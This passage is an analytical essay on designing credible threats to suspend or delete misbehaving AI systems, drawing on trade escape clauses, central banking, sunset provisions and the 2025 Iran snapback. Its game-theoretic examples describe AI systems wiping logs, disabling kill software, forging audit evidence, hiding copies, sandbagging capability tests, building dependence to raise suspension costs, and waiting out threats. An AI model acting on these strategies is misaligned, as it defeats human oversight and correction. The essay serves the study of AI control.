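Cancellation helps in even more cases if the target dislikes risk. Someone punished for a real offence still has the proceeds, while an innocent person loses the same amount from a lower starting point, which hurts a risk-averse person more. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this in two laboratory experiments where participants decided whether to steal from one another under various probabilities of wrongful punishment and wrongful acquittal. Both errors led to more theft, and wrongful punishment had the stronger effect. The difference disappeared once Rizzolli and Stanca controlled for the expected gain from stealing, so participants don't seem to have been reacting to unfairness itself. AI systems may not have human attitudes to risk, but a system that did would be easier to deter by sparing the innocent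 than by catching more of the guilty.

### When circumstances change

Neither c nor h appears in the condition for deterrence. So if suspending the system becomes ten times as costly for the humans, an unstoppable device deters as well as before, and the humans bear the full increase.

The cost is quite likely to grow as customers build a useful system into their work. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security vendor Illumio warns that losing a model suddenly could disrupt workflows overnight, and another executive expects smaller companies to be the most exposed because they tend to depend on one model. A suspension can also reach much further than the problem that prompted it. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes two models that the company had to disable for every customer. If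 c rises from 5 to 60 after the humans have bound themselves, false alarms alone cost them 0.1 × 80 = 8 per period instead of 2.5, and they might never have made the commitment had they expected this.

The system's incentives can change too. Suppose it gains access to something more valuable, and g rises from 10 to 35. The threat only deters misconduct worth up to 32, so the system now misbehaves. The device still suspends it nine times in ten, and each suspension leaves the humans 5 worse off even though the threat no longer works. If they could revise the threat, they would raise L or improve the monitor.

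Mohseni advises building commitment devices early, partly because a device has to hold against a party that may later be able to outthink its enforcers. But early on, humans also know least about what AI systems will be like and how much people will depend on them.

### The value of waiting for information

Environmental economists worked out in the 1970s how valuable it can be to delay an irreversible decision. The two classic papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), which used the example of a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

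The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, compares farming a forest with preserving it. If the forest turns out to be precious, preserving it is worth 320, against 140 for farming. If it is ordinary, preserving it is worth only 60. Someone who waits to find out can choose the better use in either case, and the chapter puts the expected value of waiting at 232, more than the value of clearing the forest at once or protecting it for good.

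The same reasoning applies to deleting an AI system. Suppose the monitor has fired, and the humans think there is a 30% chance that the system is harmless. Punishing a guilty system is worth 10 to them, all costs included, perhaps because other systems will take note. Punishing a harmless one does harm of 20. If they delete the system now, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

That is better than doing nothing, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours deletion. But suppose they can suspend the system until they know the truth, at a cost of 1. If it is guilty they delete it, and if it is harmless they restart it. The expected value is

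0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

The humans lose the difference of 5 by deleting the system at once. They would also lose it with a device that deletes the system automatically, because the device can't use anything they learn later.

Economists call this gain quasi-option value. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the ignorance. In the example, if an inquiry has a 50% chance of settling the matter, and the humans otherwise have to decide on the evidence they started with, suspending first is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 3. It remains the better choice unless the chance of an answer falls below one in six.

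Arrow and Fisher's argument also assumes that the information arrives whatever one decides. Hanemann (1985) calls this independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value*. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier considers cases where only the irreversible act produces information, such as the release of genetically modified organisms, and finds that the argument for waiting can then disappear. This is probably less of a problem for AI. Deleting a system might show whether it was behind a series of incidents, but suspending it would show the same thing.

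A more serious difficulty is that waiting can also have irreversible results. The OECD chapter mentions global warming, where damage builds up while governments gather evidence. Suppose a guilty system has a 10% chance of escaping from suspension before the inquiry ends. If the humans would lose 50 from an escape, suspending first is worth 0.7 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50) − 1 = 1.8, slightly more than deleting at once. If they would lose 100, suspending first is worth −1.7, so immediate deletion is better. The argument for keeping options open is therefore strongest for systems humans can reliably contain, and may fail for the most dangerous ones.

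### When the system has nothing left to lose

Suppose a monitor has caught a system copying files, and software that nobody can stop will delete the system at midnight. The system loses 40 if it stops misbehaving now, but only 37 if it first wipes the logs, which is worth 3 to it, so it wipes them. It also has every reason to try to disable the software if there is any chance of succeeding. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, makes the same point about states: one that expects to be attacked whatever it does may take desperate steps to prevent the attack.

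California's three-strikes law was a harsh and inflexible threat that greatly increased the sentences of repeat offenders for a broad set of crimes. *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* found that under the law, people with one strike became 20% less likely to take part in crime, and those with two strikes 28% less likely. But because minor and serious crimes now carried similar penalties, the crimes that people with two strikes did commit were more often violent, by 9 percentage points. Some offenders also moved to neighbouring states with milder laws. An AI system that can reach several companies' computers might likewise misbehave wherever the commitment to punish it doesn't apply.

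*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of a book about coercion between states, calls the conflict between a believable threat and a believable assurance the "assurance dilemma". Saddam Hussein made concessions over Iraq's weapons in the 1990s, but stopped when he concluded that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. The chapter also cites research by Andrew Miller on the International Criminal Court. Armed groups linked to people the court had indicted sharply reduced their attacks on civilians at first, but the attacks returned to their earlier level if the court didn't lift the indictments. The court is poor at arresting people, so much of its influence seems to have come from the prospect that it would lift the indictments.

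According to the same chapter, a target may refuse to confess anything because doing so would reveal further misdeeds that its coercer might also punish. Iraq's leaders, for example, tried never to reveal more than they thought their opponents already knew. Suppose humans want a suspended AI system to tell them where it has hidden copies of itself. If each copy they find automatically triggers another punishment, the system does best to say nothing. Humans who can waive those punishments can give it a reason to talk, provided that it believes them. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that a reputation for restraint helps make such promises credible. A developer can hardly earn that reputation if its software leaves it no chance to hold back.

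Even without the power to cancel, humans can avoid part of this problem by holding some of the sanction back after the first offence. In the running example, a device could impose a loss of 25 for the original misconduct and reserve 15 for anything the system does after the monitor has fired. The initial threat still works, since 0.8 × 25 = 20 is more than 10. The reserve deters further misconduct worth up to 0.8 × 15 = 12, so the system leaves the logs alone. However, the initial threat now deters misconduct worth only up to 20 instead of 32. Humans can't divide deletion up like this, so they have no further sanction to threaten against a system that is certain to be deleted.

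### Why v1 is not a fixed number

The analysis above of the benefits of cancellation assumes that humans can set v1 and v0 in advance, but v1 results from decisions they make after the offence. In the basic example, they save 5 by letting a guilty system off and 25 by letting a harmless one off. If nothing else matters to them, they do both every time. Then v1 and v0 are both 1, the left side of the condition is 0, and the threat deters nothing. The finding that humans can cancel 71% of deserved punishments and still deter doesn't help if their freedom to cancel leads them to cancel every punishment.

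Conscientious humans who want to punish the guilty face a subtler version of this problem. The better a threat deters misbehaviour, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 systems misbehave. The monitor catches 9 of them and also flags 99 of the 990 that comply, so only about 8% of its alarms are genuine. Using the values from the suspension example, deleting every flagged system would be a disaster, and even an inquiry isn't worth it, since it costs 1 and has an expected benefit of about 0.8. The sensible response is to ignore each alarm, but once the systems realise this, more of them will misbehave.

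How common misbehaviour must become before the humans will punish depends on whether they can investigate. If they must choose between deleting a system and letting it go, they will punish only when more than two thirds of alarms are genuine, which with this monitor requires about 18% of systems to misbehave. If they can suspend a system while they investigate, an inquiry is worthwhile once 10% of alarms are genuine, which requires only a little over 1% to misbehave. Easy investigation therefore makes a revisable threat much more credible, but only because punishing a guilty system is worth 10 to the humans. If they gain nothing from punishing, as with a single system whose offence nobody else will hear about, they have no reason to investigate.

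Humans therefore need a power to cancel that they will use for harmless systems but not for guilty ones. Cancelling saves them 25 if the system is harmless and 5 if it is guilty, so if they had to give up an amount between the two to cancel, cancelling would be worthwhile only for a harmless system. Escape clauses, sunset provisions, human vetoes and renegotiation-proof punishments are attempts to keep v1 low without giving up the power to stop.

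## Escape clauses

An escape clause is a condition that humans write into a commitment in advance, under which they won't carry out the punishment. For example, a developer could install software that suspends any system the monitor flags, unless an outside auditor finds from network records that the system didn't do what the monitor reported. An escape clause is narrower than a general power to cancel, which would let humans release a guilty system simply because customers want it back. With an escape clause, humans set the ground for release before the offence, and someone has to show that it applies.

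Whoever writes a clause has to settle four things:

- the ground for release
- who verifies it
- what humans pay for using the clause
- what happens when the evidence is unclear

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, describe an escape clause in American trade law. The United States has promised to keep its trade barriers low, but it can raise them temporarily to protect an industry, only if a government commission finds that imports have seriously injured that industry. Under the international rules, the exporting countries could then demand compensation or retaliate. Between 1975 and 1990 the commission took on 92 cases under this law, and 13 industries won protection.

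An escape clause with vague grounds is hardly better than discretion. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a country could devalue its currency if it faced a "fundamental disequilibrium", but even economists couldn't agree on what that meant. Countries used the clause often, and according to Rosendorff and Milner the system achieved only limited cooperation. A clause that released an AI system whenever suspension would be "disproportionate" would probably also be used often and weaken the commitment.

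The rule for unclear evidence matters more with an AI system than with an injured industry, because a guilty system may be able to make the evidence unclear. If doubt leads to release, a guilty system has an incentive to wipe its logs. If the suspension stands until someone shows grounds for release, wiping the logs doesn't help it, but a harmless system that lost its logs by accident stays suspended. This is a reason to attach escape clauses to reversible sanctions, since humans can still restart the system if better evidence turns up.

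### Why using the clause has to cost something

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two countries have agreed to keep trade barriers low. In each period, firms press their government for protection, and nobody can predict how hard. Suppose a country values the future of the agreement at 18. It would usually gain less than 10 by breaking the agreement for one period, but occasionally it would gain 30. If any breach ends the agreement for good, the country will break it the first time it stands to gain 30.

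An escape clause would let a country raise its barriers for one period, pay a price, and return to the agreement. If the price is 10, the country uses the clause when raising barriers would gain it 30 and otherwise complies. If the price is 1, it uses the clause nearly all the time, so the agreement achieves very little. If the price is 25, the country would rather lose the agreement, worth 18, than pay, so the first severe shock ends cooperation, just as it would without a clause.

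Rosendorff and Milner prove that there is always a price at which both countries are at least as well off with the clause as without it. They also note that under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, governments invoked the formal escape clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used the rules against dumping, which required no compensation, over 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. These figures can't separate the effect of requiring compensation from that of requiring proof, because the formal clause also had the most demanding standard of evidence. Rosendorff and Milner count the trouble of proving injury as part of the price.

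A country in this model pays without being forced, because the others would otherwise treat its breach as the end of cooperation. An international body only has to report whether it paid. A developer that releases a suspended AI system is in a similar position if other systems are watching, because releasing it without paying would destroy the developer's credibility with them. But if that credibility is worth only 12 to the developer and the price is 15, the developer will release the system without paying and accept the loss of credibility. If there is only one system and nobody is watching, the developer won't pay anything. So the developer has to hand over the money beforehand, or someone else must be able to collect it.

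An escape clause can also make parties more willing to commit. Rosendorff and Milner argue that many governments would never have signed trade agreements without one. Likewise, a developer might refuse to install a punishment device that it could never stop, but accept one that it could stop for a known penalty.

### A price that separates guilty from harmless systems

Releasing a guilty system saves humans c = 5, and releasing a harmless one saves them c + h = 25. If they must give up k to release a system, and k is between 5 and 25, humans who know whether the system is guilty will release it only if it is harmless.

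They rarely know the truth for certain. If q is the chance that the system is harmless, release saves 5 + 20q on average, so humans release the system only if

q > (k − c) / h

With k at 15, they need to think it more than 50% likely that the system is harmless. A higher price makes them demand stronger evidence, but also leaves them with less of the saving when they are right:

| Price of release (k) | Chance of harmlessness above which humans release | Saving on a system they know to be harmless |
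|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 25% | 15 |
| 15 | 50% | 10 |
| 20 | 75% | 5 |
| 24 | 95% | 1 |

A price of 15 fails when the threat works well, though it seems like a sensible compromise. In the earlier example, 10 systems in 1,000 misbehaved, and the monitor flagged 9 guilty systems and 99 harmless ones. Humans who know nothing more will pay 15 to release each flagged system, so the threat deters nothing.

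Humans can avoid this by setting a smaller penalty for releases they can justify. Suppose an auditor examines every flagged system and clears 90% of the harmless ones and 10% of the guilty ones. About 10 harmless and 8 guilty systems remain uncleared, so an uncleared system is 55% likely to be harmless. Releasing it spares humans an average loss of 16. If there is no penalty for releasing a cleared system and a penalty of 20 for releasing any other, humans will release the cleared systems and punish the rest.

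At these rates of release, the threat still deters misconduct worth up to 32, as in the earlier table, and the humans lose 0.25 per period to false alarms instead of 2.5, plus the auditor's fee. If release cost 20 for cleared systems too, the humans would lose 2.05 per period to false alarms, so a flat price would remove most of the clause's benefit.

If only 1 system in 1,000 misbehaved, even an uncleared system would be about 92% likely to be harmless, and humans would pay 20 to release it. If the price were 25, doubts about guilt would never be enough to make them pay, however rare misconduct became.

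These calculations assume that whoever decides on release bears all of c and h. Much of the harm from suspending a harmless system may fall on customers, or on the system itself if its interests count. If the developer bears only 4 of the 20, it saves 5 by releasing a guilty system and 9 by releasing a harmless one, so the price has to be between 5 and 9. If it bears none of the 20, it saves 5 in either case, and no price will lead it to release only harmless systems.

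### Paying to override the commitment

There can also be reason to spare a harmful system, for example if suspending it has become far more expensive than anyone expected. An escape clause that covers only false alarms doesn't allow for this.

Central banking offers a model. Governments are tempted to let inflation rise to boost employment, and people who expect this raise their prices and wages in advance. One proposed remedy was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but such a banker does too little to protect employment after a severe shock. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that can overrule the banker but suffers a loss if it does. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, a Boston Fed paper, summarises her result that the bank responds proportionately more strongly to large disturbances than to small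 ones. After a small shock, the government would lose more than it gained by overruling the banker, so the banker can hold firm. After a large shock, it would gain more than it lost, so the banker gives way to avoid being overruled.

An override limits what humans can lose from a commitment to punish. Suppose they can stop any suspension by paying 25, and the cost of suspending a system rises from 5 to 60, as in the earlier example. False alarms then cost them at most 2.5 per period instead of 8. But they will also pay to release systems they know to be guilty, since 25 is less than 60.

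The shocks in Lohmann's model come from outside, but an AI system may be able to influence how much harm its suspension would do. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that this harm will exceed 25 by the time anyone catches it, the threat deters it from misbehaving for gains of up to 16 instead of 32. A system that stood to gain 20 would then have good reason to make a few hospitals dependent on it before misbehaving. Humans can raise the penalty for using the override, but then they lose more in a real emergency. It seems better to limit the harm from suspension, for instance by keeping a replacement ready to take over the system's work.

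### Who checks, and who makes sure they do

Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do but always wants to go further than you would like. You can check what they know, at a cost. If the cost is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. They decide freely up to the threshold, but to go beyond it they have to ask for a check, and they then get whatever it shows to be right.

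In the AI case, the better-informed party might be the team that runs the system, which knows more about the incident than the company's board but also wants the system back. Suppose the board lets the team shorten a year's suspension by up to a month without an audit, and requires one for any larger reduction. If the loss of 40 builds up evenly over the year, an offender still loses nearly 37 when the team grants the full month. Minor corrections therefore weaken deterrence very little, and the board pays for audits only when the team seeks a larger reduction.

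Halac and Yared find that when checks are more expensive, the best rule may require them only for intermediate requests. The team would then need an audit to waive half the suspension, but might be free to waive nearly all of it without one. This perverse-sounding rule depends on the board being able to bind itself to act inefficiently after a check. If it can't, the threshold with an escape clause is always best. The board probably can't, because it will find it hard to keep a system suspended after reading a report that clears it.

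Humans still have to commit to checking. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) analyses a principal who verifies people's claims at a cost and penalises those who lie. With the right rule nobody ever lies, so the principal must keep paying for checks that never find anything. After a few years without a false claim, a developer will be tempted to cancel the audits, and a system that notices this can safely start making false claims. Part of the credibility problem therefore moves from the punishment to the checks. It is smaller there because an audit is cheaper than a suspension, and the developer can pay the auditor years in advance so that skipping an audit saves nothing.

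### What the price could be, and who would receive it

Countries that use trade escape clauses take on some burden, such as lowering another trade barrier, accepting retaliation, drawing up a plan to restructure the protected industry, or proving injury. A developer that used an escape clause could similarly forfeit a deposit, delay its next model, or submit to a year of extra inspections.

Who receives the payment affects everyone's incentives. Paying the released system would reward it for setting off the monitor. A regulator that kept the money would profit from every false alarm. A single outside firm might agree to return most of the payment, as with the forfeited bond in the earlier example. Rival developers would have a reason to watch for unpaid releases, as trading partners do, but they might also report incidents that never happened. A fund for people harmed by AI systems has fewer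 of these problems, because nobody can easily make a private deal with all of its beneficiaries. With such a fund, the payment is also a loss only to the developer, not to humans as a whole.

The price is hard to set because it has to lie between two costs that nobody knows precisely and that will change. If suspension actually costs the developer 16, a price of 15 would not stop it from releasing guilty systems. A fixed price also becomes trivial for a company whose revenue doubles every year, so the price should probably be a share of revenue.

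Under GATT, some governments avoided the escape clause because they found it too burdensome. They pressed exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily", which protected domestic industries without using the clause. In the trade negotiations that ended in 1994, governments banned these arrangements and made the clause less burdensome by removing the right to retaliate for the first three years of each use. A developer could also avoid a very burdensome clause, most simply by making the monitor less sensitive so that it rarely fires. An outside body would have to control the monitor's settings for the clause's requirements to have much effect.

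### When the system shapes the evidence

An industry that claims injury can hire lawyers and present its accounts selectively, but it doesn't write the commission's records. An AI system, however, may have produced the logs that the auditor reads or written the software that stores them, and the auditor may be using another copy of the same model to search them.

If a guilty system can alter its records so that the auditor clears it half the time instead of 10% of the time, the largest gain that the threat deters drops from 32 to 17.6, as in the earlier table. Honest systems are also worse off, because a clean record is no longer evidence of innocence once every guilty system can produce one.

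Humans can use the 15 they held back in the earlier example to threaten further punishment for forging evidence. A system that forges nothing loses 25. A system that forges its logs loses nothing if it succeeds and 40 if it fails, so the threat deters it only if its chance of success is below 37.5%.

It is better to rely on evidence the system couldn't reach, such as traffic records kept by the data centre's owner or logs on the servers of whoever reported the incident. Mohseni recommends that developers draw monitors from outside the population of AI systems they monitor, and the same advice seems sensible for auditors.

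Some grounds for release, however, depend on the system's own behaviour. Suppose a clause releases a system if tests show that it lacks the skill to have carried out the attack. A result by Mohseni undermines such a clause. In Mohseni's model, an AI system is either highly capable or not, and either aligned (it cares about human interests) or misaligned, and neither trait predicts the other. Humans test the system and then either halt it or let it continue. A highly capable system can hide its ability at some loss to itself, though the test may reveal it.

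Suppose humans gain 10 by letting a capable, aligned system continue and lose 30 if it is misaligned, and that 30% of capable systems are misaligned. Continuing with a system they know to be capable is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 to the humans, so they halt it. Suppose also that the system gains 10 if it continues, that it loses 1 by hiding its ability, and that the test catches half of the systems that hide. Hiding is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the system and honesty is worth 0, so it hides. The calculation is the same whether or not the system is aligned. If anything, an aligned system has slightly more reason to hide, because it also values the good it would do by continuing.

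Mohseni proves that in every equilibrium of the kind the paper considers, all highly capable systems hide their ability, provided that systems lose little enough by hiding and highly capable ones aren't too common. If one system in five is highly capable, then with these numbers about 11% of the systems that test as weak are highly capable. If the test never caught a system hiding, the figure would be 20% and humans would learn nothing from the result. In either case, humans can't use the result to tell which systems are misaligned. Catching a system hiding doesn't help with that either, since 30% of the systems caught are misaligned, the same share as among all highly capable systems. A clause that treated hiding as proof of misalignment would therefore mostly punish aligned systems.

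Mohseni notes that researchers have already got language models to underperform deliberately on ability tests. This does not show that a model would do so unprompted to avoid a halt. The proof assumes that the model values continuing to run and expects humans to halt any capable system. It also assumes that hiding abilities is equally burdensome for aligned and misaligned systems. If developers trained systems to be averse to deception, and the training worked mainly on the aligned ones, openness might become a sign of alignment. But a misaligned system could then gain by being open too.

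Humans in the model halt any system they know to be capable, however well it behaves, so a well-behaved system that reveals its abilities has no assurance of being left alone. Mohseni advises against making a halt depend on capability alone. An escape clause is safer if it depends on facts about the incident, such as whether the files left the building or an employee approved the transfer. A harmless system can then let the auditor see everything without giving humans a new reason to stop it. But an audit may still reveal abilities that humans hadn't known about, for example if it shows how the system, with permission, got into a restricted server. If humans respond by tightening its restrictions, other systems will learn to withhold evidence of their innocence.

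## Sunset provisions and renewal

An escape clause covers only the circumstances its drafters foresaw. A sunset provision handles unforeseen circumstances more crudely, by setting a date on which the commitment lapses unless humans renew it.

An expiry date can apply to a threat or to a sanction that humans have already imposed. For example, a developer might announce that for the next three years, software will suspend any system the monitor flags, or a suspended system might restart automatically after a year. When a threat expires, humans are no longer bound by a promise they may have come to regret, but the system can also misbehave without facing that punishment. If a sanction has an end date, the system can know from the start how much it will lose and have some assurance that the loss will stop.

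Whoever writes an expiring threat also has to decide whether it covers offences discovered after the expiry date. If the power to punish ends on that date, a system that can hide an offence for six months can commit it in the last six months without being punished. The law can prevent this by keeping offenders liable for what they did before the date. Under American federal law, penalties under a temporary statute survive its expiry unless the statute says otherwise. A law can also have no expiry date, as is the case with the AI Kill Switch Act.

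### Who has to act

A sunset provision makes a threat or sanction end, rather than continue, if humans do nothing. This matters little to a single attentive person but a great deal to a group that is slow or divided.

If a council has five members who can each block any decision, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to a proposal, the chance that nobody blocks it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the council has to approve each suspension after the monitor fires, p is 0.9 × 0.33, or about 0.29, barely above the break-even point of 0.25. If the suspension goes ahead unless the council approves its cancellation, p is about 0.61. Leaving false alarms aside, this change of default doubles the largest gain that the threat deters, from about 12 to about 24.

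The default also affects how strong the assurance is. A suspended system that has done everything humans asked has a 33% chance of release if the council must approve its release, and a 67% chance if the council must approve continuing the suspension.

The safer default depends on how bad each mistake would be. If humans would lose 20 by keeping a harmless system suspended and 100 by releasing a dangerous one, releasing a system by default is better only when it is more than 83% likely to be harmless.

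### Why states put end dates on agreements

States usually don't bind themselves for as long as possible, even when they want others to trust them. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, a reply to a legal scholar who had treated long-lived treaties as more serious, Koremenos (2019) notes that most of a random sample of 234 international agreements are finite. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, a chapter of her 2016 book on the same sample, over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have an end date.

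Her explanation is that states expect to learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains between them. In the model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001), the more uncertain states are about that division, the more they want to limit the agreement's duration and renegotiate. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) adds that finite duration becomes more attractive the more the parties dislike risk, and less attractive the more it costs. Her sample supported these predictions.

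Her best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilize the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries whose harvests were growing fast wanted room to expand. No permanent division would have satisfied both groups, but both could accept one that lasted a few years. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

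By the same reasoning, an end date can make a punishment device more durable. In the earlier example, the humans' loss from suspending a system rose from 5 to 60, so they lose 8 per period to false alarms. Suppose they could still get out of the commitment, perhaps by rewriting the software, but would lose 50 in money and credibility by doing so. Suppose also that they value a payoff one period later at 0.95 of its value now. If the device has no end date, they expect to lose 8/(1 − 0.95) = 160 by keeping it, so they get out. If it has seven periods left, they expect to lose about 48, so they keep it. A system that foresees this should take the shorter commitment more seriously, at least until it expires.

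But coffee exporters all wanted some agreement to follow the first, whereas an AI system under threat would prefer that the threat lapse. Koremenos (2001) also found that noise works against renegotiation, because parties can't learn how an agreement is working if outcomes vary for unrelated reasons. The problem is worse with threats against AI systems, because a harmless system and one waiting for the threat to expire behave identically until it does. Ten periods without misbehaviour therefore give humans almost no evidence about which one they have.

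Humans can learn how often the monitor raises false alarms and how much a suspension disrupts their work, but only when the device fires. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson 2018) argues that states renegotiate treaties that protect foreign investors after learning the legal and political consequences of their promises. If the threat always deterred the AI and the device never misfired, humans would get no such experience unless they ran drills.

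### Waiting out the threat

Suppose a threat lapses after T periods and an AI system behaves until then. Its gain of 10 arrives T periods late, so the system values it today at

δ^T × g

where δ, the discount factor, is how much the system values a payoff one period later, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as now). If T is 10, waiting is worth about 6.0 at δ = 0.95 and about 9.0 at δ = 0.99. A patient system loses very little by waiting, so the sunset postpones its misconduct and does not deter it.

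When software suspends offenders, the threat remains credible until the commitment expires, because the software works the same way on the last day as on the first. A threat that relies on the punisher's reputation collapses earlier through backward induction.

Humans can renew the threat. Let r be the probability that they do so at each expiry. After T periods the system either takes its gain, with probability 1 − r, or finds itself where it started. If W is the value of waiting, then

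W = δ^T × [(1 − r)g + rW]

and solving for W gives

W = δ^T(1 − r)g / (1 − rδ^T)

With g = 10 and T = 10:

| Chance of renewal at each expiry (r) | Value of waiting, δ = 0.95 | Value of waiting, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Even a 90% chance of renewal leaves the patient system with nearly half its gain. As δ approaches 1, the value of waiting approaches 10 for any chance of renewal below 100%, because the threat will eventually lapse and the system hardly discounts the delay.

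Waiting has one effect that favours the humans. If the system can take its 10 only once, misbehaving today gives up the chance to do so safely later. With δ = 0.99 and no renewal, it compares 10 − 40p from misbehaving now with 9.0 from waiting, so a probability of punishment of 0.03 is enough to keep it waiting. At r = 0.9 it has less to wait for, and p has to be about 0.13, compared with 0.25 without any sunset. A short-lived threat can therefore deter the system until it expires even if punishment is quite unlikely. If the system can repeat the offence, misbehaving today doesn't use up its later opportunity, and the threshold stays at 0.25.

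The humans' decisions at each expiry also depend on what they have seen. If the system's clean record leads them to think the threat is unnecessary, and r falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the value of waiting rises from 4.9 to 8.3 for a patient system, which gives it a reason to keep its record clean. Basing renewal on how well the monitor works and the losses a suspension would cause would be safer.

Rolling renewal keeps a threat's expiry date years away. A developer could extend the threat every year so that it always has ten years to run. If the developer stopped extending it, both sides would know years in advance when it would end. *Contracting on Time* (2005) finds something similar in a model of two firms that trade over time and have to invest in the relationship. The firms invest efficiently under either a series of fixed-term contracts that they constantly renegotiate or an "evergreen" contract,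 which runs until one side gives notice. For a threat, a long notice period gives humans time to prepare other defences, but it also binds them for years after they change their minds.

### When delay is worth having

Suppose an offence would cause the humans a loss of 10 and their own discount factor is 0.95 per period. Delaying the offence by ten periods cuts the loss to about 6 in today's terms. If there is a 50% chance that they find another way to prevent the offence in the meantime, the expected loss falls to about 3. A developer who expects better monitors or better-understood systems within a few years could reasonably accept a threat that only delays the offence.

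The calculation changes if misconduct becomes more harmful as the system grows more capable. If the harm grows by 10% a period, an offence that would do 10 units of harm today would do nearly 26 ten periods from now, or about 15.5 in today's terms, so humans would have been better off if the system had misbehaved at once. If they have a 50% chance of preventing the later offence, the expected harm falls to about 7.8, and delay is worthwhile again. Delay therefore helps only if humans' defences improve quickly enough to keep up with the system. Mohseni argues that humans lose leverage over time. If so, relying on better defences is risky, because humans may be unable to renew a threat once it lapses.

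### Can an AI system wait?

Developers will have replaced many systems by the time the threat expires. A system with a 10% chance of retirement in each period has a 65% chance of being retired within ten periods, so postponing its misconduct usually prevents it. At δ = 0.99, however, waiting is then worth only (0.99 × 0.9)¹⁰ × 10, or about 3.2, instead of 9.0. The system is therefore more tempted to misbehave now, and p has to be about 0.17 to deter it.

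A developer that knows when it will retire a system can set the threat to expire after that date, so that it never lapses while the system is running. But the threat still weakens as retirement approaches, because the system has less left to lose. If the loss of 40 builds up evenly over a year's suspension, a system with two months left can lose less than 7, so even certain punishment won't deter misconduct worth 10.

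Both calculations assume that the system cares only about what it does itself. If it wants some outcome and expects its successor to want the same thing, it can leave the misconduct to the successor and lose nothing by being retired. Whether the successor shares its aims depends on how the developer trains the successor, and the system may not be able to tell. Copies that pursue the same goal can also wait, since retiring one leaves the others.

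### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

Between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council imposed a series of sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit the programme in return for sanctions relief. The other governments' threat to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal was hard to make credible, because doing so would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

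Resolution 2231 (UN, 2015) reversed the default. Any country in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, and if it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and no other member could veto their return. Galbraith (2021) calls this kind of clause a trigger termination because it lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Resolution 2231 seems to have been the first to give that power to individual states.

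The resolution gave Iran some protection. Sanctions relief would continue if the complaining country reported within the 30 days that Iran had fixed the problem. Under a sunset provision, the arrangement, including the power to restore sanctions, would end on 18 October 2025 unless a country had already used that power.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran later far exceeded the agreed limits. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the deal. France, Germany and the United Kingdom did not use their own snapback power until the summer of 2025. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) records that by then they were accusing Iran of holding more than 40 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium. Several hundred kilograms of it, enriched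 to 60%, were unaccounted for after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June.

The 18 October expiry forced a decision because, as the Middle East Institute pointed out, any new sanctions after that date would need fresh votes that Russia or China could veto. The snapback took 30 days, so the three governments had to give notice by mid-September or lose it. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. A commentary in PubAffairs Bruxelles favoured an extension because the Europeans would lose their leverage whether they used the snapback or let it expire. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* doubted that a short extension would be enough, since Iran and the United States had both hardened their positions on enrichment.

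Iran didn't accept the offer, and the three governments gave notice on 28 August. By 10 September Iran had agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, on how to resume inspections, but the agreement set Iran no deadlines. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension got the same four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired.

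The reversed default worked as intended, since Iran's friends on the Council couldn't block the sanctions. But the snapback was automatic only once somebody started it, and doing so would probably end the deal, because Iran had said in 2015 that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Iran could therefore break the limits for years with a fair chance that nobody would act. It also had less reason to comply after 2018, when it lost much of the relief it had bargained for while still within the limits, so the case can't show how well the threat would have worked if compliance had still protected Iran from sanctions.

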